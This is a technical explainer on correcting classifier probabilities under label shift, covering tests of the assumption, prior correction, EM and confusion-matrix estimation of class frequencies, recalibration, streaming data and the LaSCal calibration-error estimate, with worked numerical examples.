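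Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, test the label-shift assumption. If it holds, the distribution of target scores must be a mixture, in some proportion, of the source score distributions for positives and negatives. Their test finds the proportion that fits best, measures the remaining distance between the mixture and the target distribution, and simulates how large that distance would be by chance under label shift. They reject label shift if the measured distance is large compared with the simulated ones.

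A good fit doesn't establish label shift. In the example with two scores, any target in which between 20% and 80% of cases score 0.8 is a perfect mixture, so the test can detect a departure from label shift only outside that range. More distinct scores make the test stricter, but it can still miss other kinds of shift. In one of Vaz and colleagues' simulations, source negatives have scores centred on 0 and source positives have scores centred on 2. If the target negatives move to 2 as well, all target scores look like those of source positives. The target then passes the test with a best-fitting share of 100% positives, although the true share is 60%.

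### The AUC implied by the corrected probabilities

Another check starts by calculating the AUC implied by the corrected probabilities. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, considers banks that have an estimate of how many borrowers will default but do not yet know which ones. Without labels, the banks cannot measure the actual AUC. They can calculate the implied AUC by counting a borrower with default probability p as a fraction p of a positive and 1 − p of a negative, then computing the AUC as usual.

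Under label shift, the distribution of scores within each class is the same in both domains, and the correction preserves the order of the scores. The *implied AUC* in the target domain must therefore equal the source AUC. If it differs, the shift cannot be pure label shift. The average corrected probability must also equal the share of positives that the correction assumed, although some methods of estimating that share from the target scores guarantee this.

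Tasche illustrates the check with a rating scale of 17 grades, a source default rate of 1% and an assumed target rate of 5%. He deliberately gives the target borrowers a grade distribution that is not a mixture of the source distributions for defaulters and non-defaulters. After the label-shift correction, the implied AUC rises from 0.802 to 0.930 and the average probability is 6.0% instead of 5%. Both figures are evidence against label shift, although a bank that looked only at the AUC might mistake the rise for an improvement.

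The criterion is necessary but not sufficient. In the example with two scores, the source AUC is 0.80, and the implied AUC after the label-shift correction is also 0.80. But if only the inputs had changed, the correction would be wrong and the true AUC would be 0.77. The check cannot detect this error, because the implied AUC is calculated on the assumption that the corrected probabilities are true.

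### What target labels add

With labels from both domains, the assumptions can be tested directly. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, measure each change by its KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ that is 0 when they are identical. The total divergence between the domains can be split in two ways:

KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y | x) = KL(y) + KL(x | y)

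For the label-shift example, the total is 0.193. The first split gives 0.066 for the inputs and 0.126 for the labels given the inputs, which rules out covariate shift. The second split gives 0.193 for the class frequencies and 0 for the inputs within classes, as label shift requires.

With real samples, none of these figures will be exactly 0, so each needs a significance test. To test whether the inputs within each class have shifted, Maia Polo and colleagues shuffle the domain marks among cases of the same class and recompute the statistic. To test whether the labels given the inputs have shifted, they replace the target labels with random draws from an estimated model of P(y | x), so the reliability of the false-alarm rate depends on that model. Either test may miss a violation when only a handful of labels are available.

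Labels can also arrive one at a time. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes a test for a correction chosen in advance, such as one taken from a regulator's specification. The test can confirm that the correction is consistent with the incoming labels, but it does not estimate the size of the shift.

### Reasoning from causes

Since the data don't show which kind of shift has occurred, people often decide by asking whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) gives the example of handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the image, so the label causes the input. How people draw a 7 does not depend on how often they write one, so if 7s become more common, P(x | y) should stay the same while P(y | x) changes, which is label shift. The same argument applies to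 diseases, which cause symptoms.

This reasoning identifies which relation is more likely to be stable, but doesn't guarantee that it has stayed stable. Lipton and colleagues point out that neither assumption holds when an unobserved variable affects both the input and the label. Disease outbreaks, the standard example of label shift, can also violate the label shift assumption. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, note that the share of positive Covid-19 cases changed at the same time as treatment protocols, the ages of infected people and the virus itself. Those other changes altered how the disease produced its effects.

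In the special case where both assumptions hold, the choice between label-shift and covariate-shift methods does not need to depend on whether the inputs cause the labels or the labels cause the inputs. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes label-shift methods as often preferable in this case, because a few class frequencies are easier to work with than high-dimensional inputs.

### When class frequencies and inputs both change

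*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) gives the example of an outbreak that mainly affects older people, while symptoms still depend on age and disease as before. Patients with the disease are now older on average, so the distribution of inputs within that class has changed and the label shift assumption fails. The covariate shift assumption also fails, because an older person with given symptoms is more likely to be ill than before. Label shift still holds among people of the same age, which suggests correcting each age group separately if the groups are large enough.

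A more general model, *factorizable joint shift*, lets the two kinds of change multiply:

Q(x, y) / P(x, y) = h(x) · g(y)

Here h depends only on the input and g only on the class. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, shows that every such shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. With two classes, the shift multiplies the odds of being positive by the same constant, g(1)/g(0), at every input. This constant is 1 in the first row of the table at the start of this section, 2 in the middle row and 4 in the last. Unlabelled data cannot determine the constant, because for any value of it some h(x) will reproduce the observed inputs. Knowing the share of positives in the target domain would determine it. A share of 0.71, for instance, would identify the middle row.

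Real mixed shifts need not follow this formula. *RLSbench* was the first large benchmark for *relaxed label shift*, in which class frequencies change freely and the inputs within each class change to a limited extent. Garg and colleagues took 56 source-target pairs from 14 datasets of images, text and tables, including tumour slides from different hospitals and hospital readmissions from different years. They randomly sampled each target twice at its original class frequencies and twice at each of four severities of class-frequency shift, which gave 560 pairs.

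"RLSbench: Domain Adaptation under Relaxed Label Shift" tested 13 methods that adapt a classifier using unlabelled target inputs. These methods often improved accuracy when class frequencies stayed about the same, but under the most severe changes in frequency, most image methods did worse than a classifier trained on source data alone. It helped to balance the classes during training, using the model's own predictions as the target labels, and to reweight the final predictions by estimated target class frequencies. Together, these two steps often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large changes in class frequency and had little effect when the frequencies did not change.

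So a label-shift correction can be useful when its assumption is only roughly true, at least if class frequencies change a lot. When they changed little or not at all, reweighting slightly reduced accuracy for three of the image methods. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and the benchmark measured accuracy, which depends only on which class is ranked first. A correction can rank the right class first and still leave the probabilities miscalibrated. In Afrin and Shihab's experiment, which scored probabilities, a label-shift correction worsened the Brier score in 49% of transfers between real tasks.

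## Correcting for changed class frequencies

When only the class frequencies have changed, correcting the probabilities takes two steps. The first is to estimate how common each class is in the new domain, and the second is to use Bayes' rule to adjust every predicted probability to those frequencies. This section starts with the second step because it is simpler.

### Prior correction

Rewriting predicted probabilities for new class frequencies is called *prior correction*. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive it from Bayes' rule. In the source domain,

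P(x | y) = P(y | x) · P(x) / P(y),

and the same holds in the target domain with Q in place of P. Under label shift P(x | y) = Q(x | y), so the two right-hand sides are equal. Solving for the target probability gives

Q(y | x) = [P(x)/Q(x)] · w(y) · P(y | x), with w(y) = Q(y)/P(y).

Here w(y) is the importance weight of class y, which says how much more common the class is in the target domain. The factor in square brackets is the same for every class. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, it drops out:

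Q(y | x) = w(y) P(y | x) / Σₖ w(k) P(k | x).

The correction therefore requires only the classifier's probabilities and one weight per class, not a model of the inputs, which may be images or long texts.

In the first example population, the share of positives rises from 50% to 80%. The weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for positives and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for negatives. A score of 0.8 becomes 1.28/(1.28 + 0.08) = 0.941, and a score of 0.2 becomes 0.32/(0.32 + 0.32) = 0.5, which are the true target rates.

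The derivation uses exact probabilities P(y | x), but calibrated scores are enough. Under label shift, the distribution of scores within each class also stays the same, so Bayes' rule applies to the score as it does to the input. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove this for scores grouped into bins.

No single temperature can make both changes. No finite temperature moves 0.2 to 0.5, and a temperature of 1/2, which moves 0.8 to 0.941, would lower 0.2 to 0.06. Unlimited target labels would not help, because the top-label calibration error on the target data is already 0, so the temperature with the lowest log loss is exactly 1. Platt scaling can remove both errors by adjusting its intercept.

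Sometimes the new frequencies are known. Saerens and colleagues give the example of a case-control study, where researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease. If 1% of the general population has the disease, a score of 0.8 from a model trained on that study's data corresponds to a probability of disease of about 0.04.

### Estimating the frequencies with EM

More often the new frequencies have to come from unlabelled target cases. Saerens and colleagues estimate them with the *EM algorithm* (expectation-maximisation), a general method for fitting models when some of the data are missing. The missing data here are the target labels. The algorithm has four steps:

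1. Start with the source class frequencies.
2. Apply prior correction to every target case, using the current frequencies.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all target cases. The averages are the new frequencies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the frequencies stop changing.

In the example, 68% of target cases score 0.8 and 32% score 0.2. The first average is 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.608, and the algorithm continues from this value.

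| Current share of positives | Corrected 0.8 | Corrected 0.2 | New share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.608 |
| 0.608 | 0.861 | 0.279 | 0.675 |
| 0.675 | 0.893 | 0.342 | 0.716 |
| 0.716 | 0.910 | 0.387 | 0.743 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 0.800 | 0.941 | 0.500 | 0.800 |

After ten rounds the estimate is 0.792, and it converges to 0.8. The last row reproduces itself, which is why the algorithm stops there.

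Each round of EM raises the likelihood of the observed scores. If a share q of target cases is positive, label shift implies that a share 0.2 + 0.6q will score 0.8. The average log-likelihood per case is then, up to a constant,

0.68 · log(0.2 + 0.6q) + 0.32 · log(0.8 − 0.6q),

which is highest where 0.2 + 0.6q = 0.68, at q = 0.8. Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might stop at a local maximum. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, later proved that it cannot get trapped in this way. The objective is a sum of logarithms of linear functions of the frequencies, so it is concave, and any standard convex optimiser can replace EM.

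Saerens and colleagues tested the algorithm on Ringnorm, an artificial two-class problem with 20 input features. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each class, then applied it to nine test sets of 1,000 cases in which the share of one class ranged from 10% to 90%, and repeated this ten times. EM's average estimate was 14.7% when the true share was 10%, 77.3% when it was 80% and 85.6% when it was 90%. With a true share of 10%, prior correction with EM's estimates raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true frequencies. When the frequencies hadn't changed, the correction lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Five rounds of EM were always enough, probably because this network separated the classes better than the classifier in the example does.

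The likelihood also provides a test of whether the class frequencies have changed. If they haven't, twice the gain in log-likelihood from using the estimated frequencies instead of the source frequencies approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are classes. On Ringnorm, the test was significant at the 1% level in all 80 test sets with changed frequencies and in none of the ten with unchanged frequencies. In the two-score example, about 50 unlabelled target cases would typically be enough to reach that level. But both the test and the estimate assume label shift.

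### Inverting the confusion matrix

A second way to estimate the frequencies needs no iteration. Treat a score of 0.8 as a positive prediction. In the source domain, 80% of positives and 20% of negatives get one, and under label shift these rates still hold in the target domain. If 68% of target cases get a positive prediction, then 0.68 = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), so

q = (0.68 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.8.

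Lipton and colleagues call the general version *black-box shift estimation*, and note that epidemiologists had used a forerunner of it in 1966. Let Cᵢⱼ be the share of source cases that the classifier puts in class i and that truly belong to class j, and let μᵢ be the share of target cases that it puts in class i. Label shift implies Cw = μ, so the importance weights are

w = C⁻¹μ.

In the example, the rows of C are (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4), μ is (0.68, 0.32), and the solution is w = (1.6, 0.4), as before. Besides label shift, the method requires that every class in the target domain also occurs in the source domain, and that C is invertible. The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated. A "soft" version uses average predicted probabilities in place of counts of predicted classes.

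The confusion matrix should come from labelled source cases that the classifier did not train on. Saerens and colleagues, who used this method as their baseline, took it from the training set. On Ringnorm, they estimated 18.1% when the true share was 10% and 80.9% when it was 90%. Counting the predictions of a classifier that is right 90% of the time in each class would give 18% and 82%, so inverting the matrix seems to have corrected almost nothing. This is probably because the network made few mistakes on its training cases, which made its confusion matrix look nearly perfect.

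Inversion also magnifies sampling noise. With 100 target cases, the share of positive predictions has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. Dividing by 0.6 turns this into 7.8 points for the share of positives. If the classifier flagged 60% of positives and 40% of negatives, the divisor would be 0.2 and the standard error about 25 points. Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind. With high probability, the squared error of the weights is at most a constant times

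(1/σ²) · (‖w‖² · log n / n + k · log m / m),

where n is the number of labelled source cases, m the number of target cases, k the number of classes and σ the smallest eigenvalue of C. In the example σ is 0.3. A perfect classifier would have 0.5, and one that could not tell the two classes apart would have 0.

An error in the estimated class frequencies changes the individual corrected probabilities. If the estimated share of positives is 7.8 percentage points too low, the score of 0.2 becomes 0.39 instead of 0.5. If the estimate is 7.8 points too high, the score becomes 0.64.

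With very small samples, inversion can estimate a share of positives above 100%. Afrin and Shihab's label-shift correction had only 16 target items. In the two-score example, 13 or more of 16 target cases would score 0.8 about 20% of the time, which is enough to produce such an estimate. The usual remedy is to set negative weights to zero, but that gives every case a probability of 1 of being positive. EM keeps its estimates between 0 and 1, but in these samples its estimated share of positives also converges to 1.

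*Regularised learning under label shifts* (RLLS), which Azizzadenesheli and colleagues proposed in 2019, reduces the noise by pulling the weights towards 1. As Garg and colleagues describe it in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, the method adds a penalty on the distance between w and 1. In outline, it chooses the weights that minimise

‖Cw − μ‖ + λ‖w − 1‖.

With λ = 0 this is plain inversion, and with a very large λ all weights are 1, so the probabilities don't change. If we square both terms and set λ to 0.01, the estimate in the example falls from 0.80 to 0.77. This small bias towards "no shift" can be worth accepting when there are few target cases or the classifier confuses some of the classes.

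### Overconfident source scores

So far the source scores have been calibrated. Suppose now that the model reports 0.95 and 0.05 for the cases it used to score 0.8 and 0.2, while the true rates stay the same. EM treats the reported scores as correct, so it converges to the q at which 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) equals 0.68, which is 0.70. Matrix inversion still gives 0.80, because it uses the measured rates of 80% and 20%, not the reported probabilities.

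Garg and colleagues derive a formula for EM's error with classifiers of this kind when the source classes are balanced. The error is proportional to both the size of the label shift and the gap between the reported and true rates. This symmetrical overconfidence therefore causes no error when the class frequencies haven't changed, and the error grows as they shift further.

But an estimator that tolerates miscalibration solves only half the problem, since Bayes' rule still has to start from the model's scores.

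| Source scores | Estimated share of positives | High score becomes | Low score becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05, EM | 0.70 | 0.978 | 0.109 |
| 0.95 and 0.05, inversion | 0.80 | 0.987 | 0.174 |
| 0.8 and 0.2, either method | 0.80 | 0.941 | 0.500 |

Even with the right frequencies, overconfident scores still give the low group 0.174 when half of its members are positive. Alexandari and colleagues report that applying confusion-matrix weights to uncalibrated predictions can lower accuracy. The remedy is to calibrate on labelled source data first. Here a temperature of 2.12 would restore the scores to 0.8 and 0.2, and EM would then give 0.80. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) does the same in an experiment with CIFAR-10 images, rescaling the scores as well as shifting them because they were miscalibrated even without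 label shift.

### Bias-corrected temperature scaling

Temperature scaling was enough in that example because the model was equally overconfident in both directions. It fails if the model gives one class too much probability on average. Suppose the true source rates are again 0.8 and 0.2 but the model predicts 0.9 and 0.4. Its average prediction is 0.65, although only half of source cases are positive, and no finite temperature brings the average down to 0.5.

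Such a bias can make EM estimate an extreme label shift where none exists. Suppose we run EM on target data identical to the source data, starting from the true frequency of 0.5. The first round returns 0.65, and later rounds raise the estimate until it reaches 1.

Alexandari and colleagues propose two safeguards. The first is to use the average source prediction (here 0.65) as the source frequency in EM, in place of the share of positive labels. They prove that this is the only choice for which EM, given enough data, finds no shift when there is none. The second is to remove the bias with *bias-corrected temperature scaling*, which adds an intercept bᵢ for each class:

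pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T + bⱼ).

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i. The temperature and intercepts are chosen to minimise log loss on held-out source data. With two classes, this is the same as Platt scaling. *Vector scaling* also gives each class its own slope. As in Platt scaling, the fitted intercepts make the average predictions match the class frequencies in the calibration data, so EM can use either as the source frequencies with the same result.

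The difference can be large. Alexandari and colleagues applied a pre-trained network to retinal photographs and changed the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 50% or 90%. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy after EM and prior correction with 1,500 calibration images.

| Calibrator | Source frequencies | 50% healthy | 90% healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Label counts | −65.3 | −91.8 |
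| Temperature scaling | Average predictions | +2.7 | +2.1 |
| Bias-corrected | Either | +4.6 | +3.7 |

In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) found the opposite on two other image datasets. With temperature scaling or no calibrator, dividing EM's estimated frequencies by label counts gave more accurate weights than dividing by average predictions. The two choices gave almost identical results with bias-corrected temperature scaling, so correcting the bias seems safest.

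On CIFAR-10, Alexandari and colleagues drew the target class frequencies at random so that a few of the ten classes dominated. With 8,000 calibration images and 8,000 target images, the median squared error of EM's weights was 0.0080 on raw scores, 0.0069 after temperature scaling and 0.0002 after bias-corrected temperature scaling. The best confusion-matrix methods had errors near 0.0009 with every calibrator. EM was therefore much less accurate than these methods on raw scores but much more accurate after bias-corrected temperature scaling, whose added intercepts accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

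Accuracy improved by 5.3, 5.5 and 5.8 points respectively, a much smaller spread. Alexandari and colleagues measured log loss and ECE only on test data without label shift, so these experiments don't directly show how good the corrected target probabilities were.

Log loss on source data predicted the benefit of adaptation better than ECE did, which offers some guidance on choosing the source calibrator. On the retina photographs with 500 calibration images, vector scaling without intercepts had a lower ECE than bias-corrected temperature scaling (2.0 against 2.2 percentage points) but a higher log loss (0.542 against 0.513). When the healthy share rose to 90%, adaptation improved accuracy by 2.2 points with vector scaling and by 3.6 points with bias-corrected temperature scaling.

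### Information lost in the confusion matrix

Once the scores are calibrated, EM does better than inversion. To explain why, Garg and colleagues show that the two methods have the same structure but summarise the inputs differently. Each method summarises every input, then fits weights so that the reweighted source distribution of the summaries matches the target distribution. Inversion uses the predicted class as the summary, while EM, like any other way of maximising the same likelihood, uses the full list of predicted probabilities.

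Estimating the share of positives from the confusion matrix is less precise than using the scores themselves, as an extension of the example shows. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives four scores, 0.95, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.05, equally often in the source domain. If scores above 0.5 count as positive predictions, the classifier predicts positive for 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, so the confusion matrix is the same as before. But a score of 0.95 is much stronger evidence than 0.65, and both count equally in the matrix. With 100 target cases, 80% of them positive, the standard error of the estimated share is about 7.8 points for inversion and 6.4 for maximum likelihood. Inversion would need about 1.5 times as many target cases to be equally precise.

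The two methods also match the distributions differently, since inversion solves linear equations and EM maximises a likelihood. To find out which difference matters, Garg and colleagues built a hybrid that maximises the likelihood but uses only the predicted class. On simulated data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the hybrid did about as well as inversion. Maximum likelihood with the full probabilities, after bias-corrected temperature scaling, had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower, so the advantage comes from using the full probabilities. In a further simulation, Garg and colleagues grouped the exact probabilities into bins, and the error fell as the number of bins grew.

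Their theory also explains why calibration comes first. Maximum likelihood converges to the true weights if the soft confusion matrix is invertible and the classifier has *canonical* calibration, meaning that among cases given the same list of predicted probabilities, the class frequencies match that list. Calibrating each class separately is not enough. With imperfect calibration, the estimated weights have one error component that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m as the number m of target cases grows, and another that depends on the source calibration error and does not shrink with more unlabelled target data.

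### A guarantee for binned probabilities

Because canonical calibration is hard to guarantee for a neural network, Podkopaev and Ramdas replace the classifier's scores with simpler estimates, for which they can prove a bound at any sample size. Their method, *label-shifted binning*, groups labelled source cases into bins by score, computes the share of each class in every bin, and applies prior correction to those shares. Each target case receives the corrected shares of its bin.

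The guarantee has two parts. First, with probability at least 1 − α, the estimated source shares in every bin m differ from the true ones by at most

εₘ = (2/√Nₘ) · √(½ · ln(M · 2ᴷ/α)),

where the difference is summed over the K classes, M is the number of bins and Nₘ the number of source cases in bin m. Second, after prior correction with estimated weights ŵ, the error in the target domain is at most

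2κ · (source error in the bin) + 2 · (largest error in ŵ) / (smallest non-zero w).

Here κ is the largest true weight divided by the smallest non-zero one, so it is 1 without label shift and grows as the shift becomes more severe. The bound assumes label shift but nothing about the classifier or the distribution of the inputs.

The bound is also very loose. In the two-score example, with 500 source cases in each bin and α = 0.05, the source probabilities are within 7.1 percentage points of the truth. In the target domain κ is 4, and the bound is 57 points even with the true weights. Guaranteeing an error of at most 5 points there would take about 65,000 source cases per bin. The typical error is far smaller than the bound. The source shares have a standard error of 1.8 points, which prior correction changes to 0.6 points for the high score and 2.8 for the low one.

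The bound is more useful for showing where errors come from. Severe shifts magnify source errors, and a given error in the weights matters most when some class has become rare. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation, where the share of positives rose from 50% to 80%, binning with estimated weights worked almost as well as with the true ones, and both were close to perfectly calibrated. Such weights can also be used to estimate the target calibration error without labels.

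### Incremental updates and efficient inference

EM averages probabilities over all target cases in every round. Zhang and colleagues' method, LEIP, instead counts predicted classes and updates the frequencies one case at a time. It first estimates the class frequencies from the predictions for the target cases where the classifier is most confident. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, applying a prior correction to each with the current frequencies and adding the case's most probable class to the count. Finally, it corrects every case with the resulting frequencies and counts the classes again.

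LEIP uses the source data to set the size of the confident group. If the classifier correctly labels at least 80% of the source cases in every class, its accuracy under label shift cannot fall below 80%, so LEIP starts with the most confident 80%.

Zhang and colleagues compared LEIP with EM and RLLS on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, using 50 random sets of target frequencies for each level of severity. The table shows the mean squared error of the weights, in thousandths, on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 calibration images.

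| Method | Severe shift, raw scores | Severe shift, bias-corrected | Mild shift, bias-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLLS | 5.27 | 4.66 | 1.38 |
| EM | 14.06 | 3.16 | 1.15 |
| LEIP | 12.62 | 2.07 | 0.33 |

LEIP had the lowest error after bias-corrected calibration, but on raw scores both LEIP and EM had much higher error than RLLS. LEIP also depends on an accurate classifier. In the two-score example, where accuracy is 80%, LEIP would return 0.68, the share of cases predicted to be positive. Prior correction with that frequency raises the score of 0.2 only to 0.35, so no prediction changes and the estimate stays at 0.68. EM and inversion both reach 0.80. LEIP's results on easy image datasets may therefore not carry over to harder problems.

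In the same experiments, prior correction under severe shift slightly raised accuracy but considerably lowered average recall, the share of each class that the classifier labels correctly, averaged over classes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current ways of adapting classifiers are not consistently effective. However, accuracy can rise while average recall falls even when the corrected probabilities are exactly right. If 85% of target cases in the two-score example were positive, the corrected low score would be 0.59, and the classifier would label every case positive. Accuracy would rise from 80% to 85%, and average recall would fall from 80% to 50%. Someone who cares about rare classes should keep the corrected probabilities and change the decision threshold.

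Other statisticians have tried to make the estimates as precise as the data allow. *ELSA* (Tian, Zhang and Zhao, 2023) estimates the weights by solving linear systems, without a calibration step. The estimator's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of source cases, and is approximately normal in large samples, which makes confidence intervals possible. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2026) extends this work to general quantities that describe the target population. Its method starts with a heuristic guess at how the outcome distribution differs between the domains, uses that guess to get a consistent estimate, and then uses the consistent estimate to get an efficient one, meaning one with the smallest possible variance in large samples. Both methods help with the first step, estimating class frequencies and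 their uncertainty, but correcting individual probabilities with Bayes' rule still requires calibrated source scores.

### Streams of unlabelled data

Class frequencies may keep changing when data arrive continuously, as with a hospital's patients or a website's posts. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call this *online label shift* in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*. In their setting, a model learns once from labelled data, then receives an unlabelled stream in which only the class frequencies change.

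The simplest approach is to apply an ordinary estimator to the most recent cases, but this requires choosing how many to include. Suppose the share of positives in the two-score example is near 80% and rises by one percentage point every 100 cases. Inversion on the last 100 cases has a standard error of 7.8 points and lags the true share by half a point on average. Using the last 1,600 cases reduces the standard error to 1.9 points but increases the lag to 8 points. Using the last 400 is a better compromise, with a standard error of 3.9 points and a lag of 2 points. The best number of cases depends on how fast the frequencies change, which is usually unknown.

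Much of this research adapts methods from *online learning*, where an algorithm updates its predictions after every new observation. These methods normally need each case's label to calculate the loss. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (2021) instead derives unbiased estimates of the expected classification error from unlabelled cases. This allows the use of two standard kinds of algorithm, one that takes small steps to reduce the estimated error and another that relies on the history of the stream. Bai and colleagues use black-box shift estimation at each time step, and note that inverting the confusion matrix can amplify small errors in it. Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023) also study streams in which labels arrive. According to *Label Shift Meets Online Learning* (2025), methods that apply offline estimators directly to streams perform worse because their estimates of the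 class frequencies are inconsistent.

EM also has an online form. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) combines EM with a prior distribution over the class frequencies. Its method works on both complete batches and streams without retraining the classifier.

Source calibration matters for the same reason whether cases arrive in a stream or in a single batch. *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift* (Jeong, An and colleagues, 2026) uses two classifiers. The *base classifier* makes the predictions, and may be of a type that cannot represent the true probabilities. A separate *auxiliary classifier*, calibrated on labelled data, serves only to estimate the current class frequencies. As unlabelled cases arrive, the algorithm updates those estimates and adjusts the base classifier to match.

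Jeong and colleagues split the adapted classifier's estimation error into one term that vanishes over time and another that depends on the quality of the calibration. More data from the stream reduces only the first term. They describe a trade-off affecting the second, which is how finely to calibrate the auxiliary classifier. Finer calibration keeps more of the information in its scores, just as the four-score example kept more than the confusion matrix, but it leaves fewer labelled source cases for each estimate, as extra bins do when measuring the ECE. They propose a calibration strategy that balances the two effects.

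## Estimating and reducing calibration error under label shift without target labels

Prior correction produces new probabilities without measuring how far off the old ones were. Under label shift, weighted source labels can replace the missing target labels in that measurement. *LaSCal*, short for label-shift calibration (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2024), derives an estimate of the target calibration error this way, then chooses the temperature that minimizes it. Moreo later used the method as a reference for label shift.

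### Replacing the target labels

Calculating a calibration error requires the frequency of each class among target cases with a given score. If z is the score for class c, Bayes' rule gives

Q(y = c | z) = Q(z | y = c) · Q(y = c) / Q(z).

Label shift leaves the distribution of scores within each class unchanged, so Q(z | y = c) = P(z | y = c). The target frequency Q(y = c) is the source frequency P(y = c) times the importance weight w(c). Substituting both gives

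Q(y = c | z) = w(c) · P(z, y = c) / Q(z).

The numerator needs only labelled source cases and a weight, which can come from any of the estimators for class frequencies. The denominator is the density of the target scores, which can be estimated without labels. LaSCal groups the scores into bins, usually 15 with equal numbers of cases, and uses the share of cases in each bin as the density.

In the two-score example, 40% of source cases are both positive and scored 0.8, and positives have a weight of 1.6. In the target domain, 68% of cases score 0.8, so the estimated frequency of positives among them is 0.40 × 1.6 / 0.68 = 0.941. Another 10% of source cases are positive and scored 0.2, and 32% of target cases have that score, so the estimated frequency there is 0.10 × 1.6 / 0.32 = 0.5. The gaps between scores and estimated frequencies, weighted by the share of target cases at each score, average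 0.192, which is the same ECE that target labels would have given.

These frequencies match the results of prior correction, and Podkopaev and Ramdas reweight binned source data in a similar way. LaSCal, however, divides by the observed density of target scores rather than the density expected under label shift. If the weights are inaccurate, the two densities can differ, and the estimated frequency can exceed 1.

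The estimate also depends entirely on the label-shift assumption. If only the inputs had changed in the example, 68% of target cases could still score 0.8 and the estimate would still be 0.192, but the true calibration error would be 0.

LaSCal's formula also differs from the ordinary ECE in that it compares the estimated frequency in each bin with each target case's own score, rather than with the bin's average score. If a bin contains calibrated scores spread evenly from 0.6 to 0.8, the ECE gap is zero, but the case-by-case gaps average 0.05. This difference is small when the bins are narrow.

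### How accurate the estimate is

Popordanoska and colleagues tested the estimate on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph nodes, using a model that predicts whether the centre of an image contains a tumour. The source data had five negatives for every positive. The ratio in the target data ranged from 5:1 (no shift) to 1:4. The estimate stayed close to the error calculated from target labels at every ratio, but its variance grew with the shift.

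The variance grows because of the weights. At a ratio of 1:4, each positive source image has a weight of 4.8. With 15 bins, one more positive image in a bin raises the estimated frequency there by 7.2 percentage points if there are 1,000 source images, and by 1.8 points if there are 4,000.

In a second test, the sample size ranged from 1,000 to 10,000, with equal numbers of source and target images. The estimate was least accurate at 1,000, where it was too high for the same reason that a calibrated model has an ECE above 0 on a small test set. Popordanoska and colleagues give 4,000 as an example of the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate. A third test kept the total number of images constant and varied the ratio of source to target images from 5:1 to 1:5. The estimate was most accurate when the two samples were the same size.

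Popordanoska and colleagues also varied the number of bins in the 2023 version of the work. The estimate agreed well with the value computed with target labels for 10, 15 or 20 bins, and less well for 50. It became less accurate as the source classes became more imbalanced.

The same version compares estimated and true errors on two datasets with more classes. Amazon contains product reviews rated one to five stars, and iWildCam contains animal photographs from automatic cameras. The errors below are averaged over classes and multiplied by 100.

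| Model and dataset | Source error | True target error | Estimated target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, Amazon | 0.92 | 2.27 | 2.02 |
| DistilBERT, Amazon | 2.37 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| ResNet-50, iWildCam | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| ViT-Large, iWildCam | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.38 |

On Amazon, the estimates are much closer to the target errors than the source errors are. On iWildCam, the advantage is smaller, and for ViT-Large the estimate is too high by almost as much as the source error is too low. Popordanoska and colleagues describe the upward bias in small samples as erring on the side of caution, but the RoBERTa estimate is too low, so users cannot treat the estimate as an upper limit.

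Inaccurate weights can make the estimated calibration error far too large. For one network on CIFAR-100, the true calibration error, summed over classes, was 65.7. Regularised weights (RLLS) gave an estimate of 64.0, while plain inversion of the confusion matrix gave 134,079. In this experiment, about half of the classes had fewer than 30 labelled source images. LaSCal uses RLLS by default because it was the most stable of the four weight estimators tested.

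### Choosing the temperature

LaSCal recalibrates the model by choosing the temperature that gives the lowest estimated calibration error on the target domain. For each candidate temperature, it divides the logits by that temperature, recomputes the probabilities and estimates the error. Ordinary temperature scaling instead chooses the temperature that minimises log loss on labelled source cases.

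LaSCal therefore shares the limits of temperature scaling and cannot correct every error that its estimate detects. In the two-score example, the temperature that minimizes the squared gaps is exactly 1, so LaSCal would measure the error correctly but leave both scores unchanged. Prior correction with the same weights would fix them. LaSCal is better suited to a model that is overconfident or underconfident across all classes.

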